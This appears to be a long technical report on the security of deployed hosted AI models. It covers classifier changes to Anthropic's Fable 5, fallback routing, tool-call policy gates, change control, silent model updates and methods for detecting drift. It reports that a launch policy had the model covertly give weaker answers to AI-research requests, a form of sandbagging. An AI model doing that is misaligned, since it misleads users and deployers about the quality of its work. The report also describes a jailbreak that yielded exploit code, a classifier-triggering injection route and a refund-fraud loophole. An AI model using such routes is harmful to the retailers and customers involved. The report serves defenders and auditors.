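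Many of those flagged requests were harmless, and flagging them was intentional. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, a band it calls the safety margin. If a user gets slightly past the classifier, the request most likely still falls within this band and does little damage. A wider margin protects better against jailbreaks but also blocks more users with harmless requests. Fable 5 had a wider margin than any previous Anthropic launch.

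Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past it. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding led to a US government order, and Anthropic then took Fable 5 offline on 12 June. Anthropic tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

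The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to only one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. The company also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a rate.

Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested the model before and after the change. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on Mercor's software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that required diagnosing faults from logs and similar data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores hardly changed on tasks that connect systems to each other (61.3% before, 59.3% after) or on a separate benchmark of professional services work (43.6% before, 43.3% after). A consultancy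 could have missed the change, while a team that used Fable 5 to investigate outages would have lost more than a quarter of its successes. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, which is plausible given which tasks were affected, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes.

In August Anthropic loosened its rules on biology. The retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, and the requests it still blocked now went to Opus 5. Within two months, under the same model name, the rules had become stricter on cybersecurity and looser on biology, and the fallback model had changed for some requests. Anthropic did not give customers a separate version of the rules that they could pin.

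Anthropic at least announced these changes and let users see the blocks. But under another of its rules at launch, Fable 5 would recognise requests about developing frontier language models and answer them less effectively without telling the user. The policy was in the model's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a day after launch that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Deployers can count refusals and complain about them, but a deliberately weakened answer looks the same as an ordinary mistake.

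### When the tests covered only Fable 5

Suppose the retailer tested its assistant on Fable 5 and then went live through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's chat apps automatically switch to another model when a request is blocked, but API customers have to turn this setting on, and the retailer's developers may never have touched it.

If they don't, the block looks like a successful response. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it carries the web's normal success code, 200, gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and may contain no text. A monitoring system that counts errors will miss it. The retailer's code might send the customer an empty email or mark the case as answered.

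If the developers do turn fallback on, some customers will get answers from a model that the security team never tested. With 100,000 sessions a month and a fallback rate of 5%, that would be 5,000 sessions a month. A retailer's rate is probably much lower, since few refund requests touch on cybersecurity or biology. But once a fallback model takes over, the API can send later messages in the same conversation straight to it for about an hour, including messages that no classifier would flag.

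Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check files, search results and material from connected services as well as the user's own words. Someone who emails the retailer could therefore include text that triggers a classifier, deliberately or not, and changes which model reads the rest of the email. If the fallback model is less resistant to prompt injection, an attacker could use this to get the email read by the more vulnerable model.

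The retailer can reduce this risk by naming up to three fallback models, in order, from those that Anthropic permits. By default, the fallback depends on the type of refusal, and Anthropic can revise its recommendations. The retailer should run every security test on each model it names and log which model answered, using the model name in each response. It also needs enough capacity on the fallback model, because the API returns the refusal if that model is overloaded.

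The test software needs the same setting. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AISI, uses a fallback model only if the tester names one. Otherwise, the tests would record refusals where real customers get answers from Opus. This concerns users of other models too. Anthropic's page on refusals covered only Fable 5 in June and now covers six models, including the small Haiku 5.5.

### Checking each action outside the model

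A deployer can't stop a provider from changing a classifier, but it can decide which actions any model may take. Several recent systems put a monitor between the agent and its tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, which treats the model as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and tracks which earlier events could have influenced later ones. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases.

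One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file could have influenced it. The same email is allowed if it draws only on a public document. This works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. When one rule allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a similar system, likewise warns that a broad permission should not override a specific restriction. If a manager at the retailer later allows "all refunds for premium customers", a ban on refunds to gift cards should still apply.

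Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the share of successful trials from 58% (52 of 90) to 98% (88 of 90), but this result covers only six hand-picked customer-service tasks.

NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues, automates the work of turning a written policy into such rules each time the policy changes. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy document, and ordinary code checks them for defects. NOMOS then uses the rules that pass to decide on each tool call within microseconds. It bases these decisions on tool results and what the user wrote, never on the agent's own claims.

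The checking step was essential. The language model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log users in. The code had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. A company that has a language model translate its policy into rules and enforces them without checking may well lock out its customers.

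With the NOMOS gate in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The agent still made almost as many compliant changes for the airline (113, compared with 119 without the gate) and made more for the shop (542, compared with 423). In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded ones made none, with no significant change in task success when the agent received an explanation of each refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks in code can raise task success, because they stop the agent from making wrong database changes that it can't undo.

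Such gates still make agents less useful in everyday work. On a set of banking tasks with prompt injections, NOMOS cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but when there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks, down from 79.2%. Its rules allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so they block payments to a thief's account but also payment of an honest bill from a new supplier. In 8 of 288 test cases, the agent still diverted an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

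### Two sensible edits that make a loophole

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy itself permits. A company can end up with such a policy through a series of edits, none of which looks wrong on its own.

Suppose two managers at the retailer each deal with a common complaint. Customers whose bank card has expired can't receive refunds, so the first manager lets the assistant pay a refund to a new card if the customer clicks a link emailed to the address on the account. Other customers have lost access to an old email account, so the second manager lets the assistant change the email address for anyone who gives the order number and postcode.

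Together, the two edits let a thief redirect a refund using only an order number and a postcode, which the retailer prints on its parcel labels. With only the first edit, the thief would need access to the customer's mailbox. With only the second, the thief could change the address, but the refund would still go to the customer's own card. The $100 limit doesn't prevent the theft, even if it applies to the total refunded on an order, because the thief needs only one refund per order. Fifty discarded labels, each used to claim an $80 refund, would cost the retailer $4,000. The fraud model may not catch this either, since it would be scoring the clean histories of fifty honest customers.

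Reviewers who looked at each edit alone would probably approve both. Checking every pair of rules is too much work, since 30 rules make 435 pairs. It is easier to note which facts each rule relies on and which it lets someone change. The first edit relies on the email address as proof of identity, and the second lets a near-stranger change it. Reviewers then have to compare only the rules that share a fact.

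To close the loophole, the retailer could refuse refunds to a new card for 30 days after a change of address. The check has to look at earlier actions because each step is allowed on its own. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language for such checks, in which an agent may make a call only if the whole sequence so far fits a permitted pattern. The retailer's sequence must cover the account's history, not just one conversation, or the thief could change the address on Monday and claim the refund in a new conversation on Friday.

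### Change control for rules

The retailer can manage changes to its rules through a process similar to the one it already uses for code. The first step is to give the whole set of rules a single version number, covering the system prompt, refund rules, routing, permissions and list of fallback models. Separate numbers for each part would hide the combinations in which loopholes arise. The software should log the version number with every conversation, along with a hash of the standing instructions the model actually received. That hash would have changed when xAI's update revived the old instructions.

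A second person should approve each change, and the release system should reject any change that lacks approval. At xAI in May 2025, a review process existed, but someone could bypass it. Reviewers can also overlook a bad line, as in the February case, so the approver should see test results next to the edited text. For rules about money, identity or access to data, the approver should come from outside the team that wants the change. At the retailer, this could be a security engineer, who isn't under the same pressure as the support managers to shorten the queue.

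Old conversations are good tests of a rule change. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls against their new rules before using them and caught one rule that refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in runs that had succeeded. The retailer could replay last month's refunds and have someone read each case in which the decision would now differ. This is quick for rules in code, but for an edit to the prompt, the retailer has to run the model again, several times per case, because different wording can change the whole conversation. The retailer should also add hostile emails to the test, since last month's customers may not have tried a loophole that the change opens.

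A staged release sends a small share of traffic to the new rules first. If the retailer gets 2,000 emails a day and starts with 5%, the new rules handle 100 of them on the first day. A fault that affects 1 in 50 emails then has an 87% chance of occurring at least once, while one that affects 1 in 2,000 has a 5% chance. Staging is good at catching problems caused by clumsy wording but poor at catching loopholes, which may do no harm until somebody notices them.

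Temporary rules need an expiry date. If the manager drops the photograph requirement for the holidays, the change should end automatically in January, so that nobody has to remember to reverse it. Restoring the old rule is also a change, and other rules may have changed in the meantime, so the retailer should test the January version in advance. It should also delete the text of retired rules from the system so that a later update can't bring them back by accident.

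These controls slow down urgent fixes. If thieves are taking $4,000 a day through the loophole, waiting two days for approval costs the retailer $8,000. The retailer can agree in advance on a few emergency actions that one person on call may take alone: switch off a tool, lower a limit, send a type of claim to human staff or restore the previous version. Each action should lapse after, say, three days unless a second person has reviewed it. Anthropic plans a similar approach for the most severe jailbreaks. It would apply preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and a team would watch for reports day and night.

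Tightening a rule in a hurry can also do harm, as it did to users who debugged software with Fable 5, so the full tests should follow within days. Fixes that loosen a rule can nearly always wait for the normal process, which needn't be slow for most edits. A change to the assistant's greeting could go out within an hour, after automatic tests and a colleague's approval. That leaves the security team time for the few edits that affect who gets paid.

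## How often do hosted models change without notice?

The retailer can put its own rules through change control, but the provider can change the hosted model without asking. Nobody knows how often providers do so without telling customers, because unannounced changes leave no public record. The evidence comes mostly from before-and-after tests and providers' own accounts of faults. It tells us more about how large such changes can be than about how common they are.

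### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is more than three years old. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4 had become more cautious by June, directly answering 5% of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21%. A popular jailbreak got direct answers to 31% of them, down from 78%. GPT-3.5 directly answered 8% of the sensitive questions, up from 2%, and the same jailbreak still worked on 96% of them.

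The code test caused the most argument. The researchers sent each model's answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and only 10% in June. Despite an instruction to output only code, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay about the first version of the paper, objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper includes that check. With the extra text removed, the judge accepted 70% of the June answers, against 52% for March, so GPT-4 had become better at programming.

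The essay distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt, and argues that the study found a change only in behaviour. It makes the same argument about a test of whether a number is prime. The first version of the paper used only primes. The essay's own test of 500 composite numbers showed that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The paper's revised test mixes both kinds of number, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. However, Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so many were even, while the essay's had no factor below 30 and were much harder to recognise. Most of the fall came from the June model not following an instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%.

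A change in behaviour can break a product even if the model has become more capable. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the format 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, apparently because it had begun to capitalise the word. Suppose the retailer's code pays a refund unless the model outputs "[no]" in lower case. After an update like this, the code would pay almost every claim the model rejected.

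The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered separately, so it isn't evidence of silent updates, though it is often cited as such. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) repeats the fall from 52% to 10% without the formatting correction and describes it as happening without any version change. A customer who had pinned the March snapshot would have seen none of these differences, while one who used the alias `gpt-4` would have seen all of them when OpenAI moved the alias to the later snapshot. In a 2023 explanation quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said that it let customers pin versions because a new one might do worse on some tasks.

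### One name, ten releases

DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, has published an unusually clear record of how often the model behind an alias can change. Its *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` from May 2024 to December 2025, an average of one every two months, though two came a week apart in September 2025. In April 2026, DeepSeek switched the name to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July.

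DeepSeek announced each of these releases, but the entries mostly list benchmark gains. None of the ten entries compares the new version's resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection with the previous version's.

The model behind a name can change even when the name includes a version number. In April 2026 `deepseek-v4-flash` meant a preview model. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a version that had new post-training, and on 10 September it retired that version and routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. If the retailer had reviewed its assistant on `deepseek-v4-flash` in June, the assistant would have been running on a third model by mid-September without any change to its code.

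Researchers outside the providers have also looked for changes in models whose names stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can point at new versions, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chishti and colleagues report a smaller case, in which a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but chance could also explain the difference, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand in the chat interface, and results varied between runs of the same prompt.

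### What pinning a snapshot freezes

Pinning the model version would have protected a customer when OpenAI switched GPT-4 to the June version. But pinning keeps only the weights constant, and Anthropic warns that the router, classifiers and sampling logic around them can still change.

Such changes are routine. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers by optimising the software that serves it, without changing the weights. Most customers would welcome the extra speed, but changes to serving software can introduce bugs.

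Pinning doesn't stop the provider from changing its default settings either. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI changed its default for cached prompts from in-memory storage to 24-hour retention for organisations without a zero-retention agreement. The retailer's prompts contain customers' names and addresses, so a privacy review that relied on the old default would have been out of date the same day. Setting such options explicitly in the code, where the model supports them, avoids some of these surprises.

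Customers can't always tell whether they have pinned a model to a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists snapshots and aliases together. The only entry is the undated name `gpt-6-astra`, and the list doesn't show whether that is a snapshot or an alias. A cautious deployer would ask OpenAI and log the model name returned with each response in case it changes.

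### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A hosted model can give worse answers even when its weights have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that had been making some answers worse for weeks by September 2025. That month, Anthropic's developer documentation, *all models*, stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change, which was a fair description of the weights.

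The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A conversation that had reached the wrong server was likely to return to it, so the errors clustered in particular conversations. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

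The second fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. The affected models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third fault was the hardest to find. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic released new code for choosing the next token. The engineers believed this code fixed an old precision problem, so they removed a workaround added the previous December. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Removing it exposed the bug, which sometimes excluded the most probable next token from the model's choices. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic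 confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests didn't detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with that day's change to the traffic. Anthropic deployed the fix for the router on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

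A customer would have struggled to notice the first fault in August. If the retailer's assistant handles 2,000 emails a day with one request each, a rate of 0.8% means 16 affected emails. In a daily test of 50 separate prompts, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that at least one went to the wrong server, and the answer might still have been acceptable. The postmortem covers answer quality and gives no figures for refusals or prompt injection, so it is unclear whether the faults also made the models easier to attack.

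Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026, this time in the software it builds on top of its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, because long waits made the program look frozen. It told users about this in the product, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained.
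- On 26 March it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour. A bug discarded it again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

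None of these changes affected the API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents. Two retailers using the same pinned model that spring could therefore have seen different behavior, depending on whether their developers used the toolkit or called the API directly.

### The same model from different hosts

Renting a model through a cloud host can reduce a customer's exposure to faults like those of 2025. The routing fault reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own API, but Anthropic puts the peak on Amazon Bedrock at 0.18% and the rate on Google Cloud's Vertex AI at less than 0.0004%. The corrupted characters didn't appear on either cloud platform. But Bedrock customers waited longer for the router repair, which was still under way when Anthropic published its postmortem. Anthropic had finished the repair on its own services and Google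 Cloud by 16 September.

A host can also retire a model on a different date from its maker. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models eleven months before Bedrock's retirement date for it. The extra months give a team time to test a replacement, but the team should check who will fix flaws in a model that its maker no longer serves.

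Numerical precision can differ between hosts too. Together AI says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact four-bit format. Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision. A test result from one host is therefore only a rough guide to how the model will behave on the other, even though customers can download and inspect the weights.

### What providers disclose

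During the 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 had become worse, the developer Simon Willison doubted that it had. He suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue (Willison, 2023). Release notes are now common, but they cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models.

The best evidence on unannounced changes to hosted models is the Silent Updates Scorecard, which Abraham and Bucknall published in August 2026. It scores nine providers and seven hosts on 29 questions, with four more for hosts. The providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere.

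| What a customer can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
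| A way to tie the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many providers document changes in the behaviour of individual versions. The text gives four of nine, but the score printed beside it is three of nine.

A security team can't always tell from a provider's safety report which served model was tested. OpenAI's detailed report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but API customers call snapshots with names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report to show which snapshots produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a served model. Its report on Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions,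 including ones without safeguards. Even with an exact snapshot name, the customer would have to trust that the provider is serving the weights, prompt and classifiers it tested. The retailer can use such reports to choose a model, but they can't replace tests of the service it calls.

The Scorecard measures disclosure, so a provider that never changed its models and wrote nothing about them would score badly. One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the providers independently, so how closely two raters would agree is unknown. Both relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and they had only partial access to Meta's API. The scores barely distinguish the hosts, since six of the seven got three points out of four. The finding that no provider offers a way to verify the served model is probably the most reliable,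 because the authors searched specifically for counterexamples.

### Contract terms that discourage testing

Outside researchers could make up for some of the missing disclosure by testing models regularly and publishing the results. But the terms of six of the nine providers restrict this or may discourage it, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which they could arguably apply to benchmarking. Among hosts, Together AI also forbids benchmarking.

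Providers sometimes enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products, and benchmarking was among the concerns, according to press reports cited by Abraham and Bucknall. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly. A provider would have little reason to object to a retailer that tests its own refund assistant, since the retailer isn't building a rival model. The risk is greater for a company that wants to publish a comparison of providers or that sells AI products itself. Both kinds of company should get written permission before testing, as should any customer of Cohere or Together AI whose security plan depends on repeated tests.

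### Why providers might not announce a change

Providers have given mostly mundane reasons for the changes, such as shortening waits and making answers less wordy. They have said less about why they don't announce more of them. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist stricter disclosure rules because these would add compliance costs, expose them to more audits and take away some flexibility. A large provider may also change its serving software so often that customers would miss the few important notices if it announced every change.

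There are also two security arguments for not announcing changes, though providers offered neither for the changes described here. The first is urgency. If a provider learns of a jailbreak that works against all its customers, giving two weeks' notice of the fix would leave everyone exposed for two more weeks. This is a good reason to change the classifier before telling customers, but it doesn't justify never telling them.

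The second argument is that a notice could help attackers. A detailed description of what a new classifier blocks would help them find ways round it, and might also lead them to a host that hasn't yet installed the fix. But customers don't need that much detail. If the retailer's assistant stops answering complaints about burns from a kettle, the date of the change and the name of the component would be enough to explain why. Even without a notice, attackers can discover that a classifier has become stricter by retrying prompts that used to work.

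A duty to give notice would not have helped in August 2025, because Anthropic didn't know about the faults. Customers who complained knew something was wrong before Anthropic found the cause.

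## How can a customer tell that the model behind a service has changed?

The retailer can check for changes without access to its provider's servers by sending the same prompts every day and comparing the answers. A hosted model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so an unchanged model can give two different replies to the same email. The retailer therefore has to use statistics to compare how often each answer comes up.

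Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The customer collects a reference sample of outputs at the time of the security review and another sample later. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, so any given answer is as likely now as it was then. If the samples differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the customer rejects that hypothesis and concludes that something has changed. A false alarm is a rejection when nothing has changed. A test's power is the share of real changes it detects, and the rest are missed changes.

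A test that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real changes, unless the customer pays for more samples. False alarms add up because the customer repeats the test so often. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would cause about 88 needless investigations, and staff would soon stop investigating. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a search for the point at which a stream of measurements changes, aiming to limit false alarms while still detecting real changes quickly.

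### Comparing samples of text

The most widely usable tests need only the text a service returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as closely as it resembles another old one. The paper measures change as the average similarity among old answers, plus the average among new answers, minus twice the average between old and new. This value should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the customer can shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times and see how often a random split gives a value as large as the real one.

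Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, taking an average of 10 answers per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It also had more than a 50% chance of detecting a single short round of fine-tuning on code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. This is encouraging because a customer can't know in advance which part of a model's behaviour will change.

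In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular host. Meta had published the weights for these models, but 11 endpoints gave answers that didn't match those weights at either of two normal precisions. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. These results are too old to show how the same hosts behave today.

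The test may also be weaker than those figures suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on smaller models that a host had secretly replaced with 8-bit quantized copies. It detected the swap less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The same paper found large differences between copies of one model running on different serving software, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean the weights have changed.

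### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These reveal much more than the text does, because a token's probability can move from 41% to 43% without changing the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because the server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several earlier requests and several later ones, then take the mean absolute difference across tokens. They then shuffle the "earlier" and "later" labels, as in the test on text.

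Researchers compared methods for detecting model changes on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They scored each method by ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher change score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670 at $146 a year, and repeating questions from an algebra exam scored 0.878 at $332 a year. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it had more trouble with LoRA, which changes the weights far less.

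The researchers then watched 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year, one of the few measured rates of change for hosted models. All but three affected open-weight models, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints appeared to change. The rate is uncertain because nobody confirmed the changes. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details, and two other companies didn't reply. At least one change looked superficial, since the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

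The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers and hosts, returned them. Providers can also restrict access later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests there, though not on OpenAI's own API.

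### Prompts on the border between two answers

Customers who get only text can still detect very small changes in a model if they choose the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It depends on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The model gives every possible token a score. At high temperatures, lower-scoring tokens still have a good chance of being chosen, while at temperature zero the model should always output the highest-scoring one.

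For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Rounding and small variations in the computation then decide between them, so the first token keeps switching when the customer repeats the prompt. The researchers call such prompts border inputs. Even a tiny change to the model will usually put one token ahead, and the switching stops. The method has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
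2. Send five of these border inputs 50 times each and record how often each first token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. For each prompt, measure how far the new frequencies are from the recorded ones. Average the five distances, and raise an alarm if the average is above a chosen threshold.

The researchers proved why ties are so useful. When a change to the model is small, the power of the best possible test depends on the ratio between how far the change moves the token probabilities (the signal) and the randomness of sampling (the noise). As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio falls to zero for a prompt with a single top token, but for a prompt with tied top tokens it grows without limit for almost every possible direction of change in the weights.

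Suppose two tokens are tied, and an update raises one token's score by 0.02 relative to the other's. At temperature 1, their probabilities would shift from 50:50 to about 50.5:49.5, and the customer would need tens of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, the same update would shift them to 88:12. If one token had instead been ahead by a full point before the update, the other would practically never appear at that temperature, before or after the update.

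### Why one border input is not enough

The simplest way to compare the samples is to raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one but not in the other. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues give a bound for each kind of error under this rule. Suppose an unchanged model has k tied tokens, all equally likely, and the customer takes m reference samples and n later ones. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

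k(1 − 1/k)ᵐ + k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

The two terms limit the chance that the reference sample or the later sample happens to lack one of the tied tokens.

The chance of missing a change in the model is at most pᵐqⁿ, where p is the share of the old tied tokens that are still in the new set, and q is the share of the new set that was already in the old one.

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and 3 later ones, the false-alarm bound is 2 × (½)⁵⁰ + 2 × (½)³. The first term is negligible, but the second is 25%, because an unchanged model will output the same token three times in a row one time in four. Missed changes are much less of a problem. If the tie has broken and only one of the two tokens now appears, p is ½ and q is 1, so the bound on missing the change is (½)⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

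A check using a single prompt would therefore almost never miss a broken tie but could give a false alarm one time in four. Using five prompts and raising an alarm if any one of them looked different would increase the false alarm rate to 76%. Averaging the distance between the old and new token frequencies across the five prompts solves this. For an exact two-way tie, each prompt's distance is ½ when all three new tokens are the same and ⅙ when they are split two to one. An unchanged model averages about ¼, while a model whose ties have all broken scores ½ every time. An unchanged model would score ½ only if all five prompts gave three identical tokens at the same check, which happens about once in a thousand checks.

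Sampling one prompt more times would also reduce false alarms, but spending the same money on several prompts is more efficient. In the researchers' experiments, five prompts sampled 10 times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

### How well B3IT works

The researchers tested B3IT on nine open-weight models that they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best text-only method, a temperature-zero version of the test by Gao and colleagues, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was just one step of fine-tuning.

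The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 73% of them with up to 1,000 prompts, and on 76% with up to 2,000. Including models that produced output only after some paid reasoning raises the figure to 78%. About two thirds of the endpoints had the five border inputs that the standard version uses. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so these figures may not hold for the most expensive models.

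A separate trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the host redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes may have been similar redirections of a DeepSeek model, and the causes of the other five are unknown.

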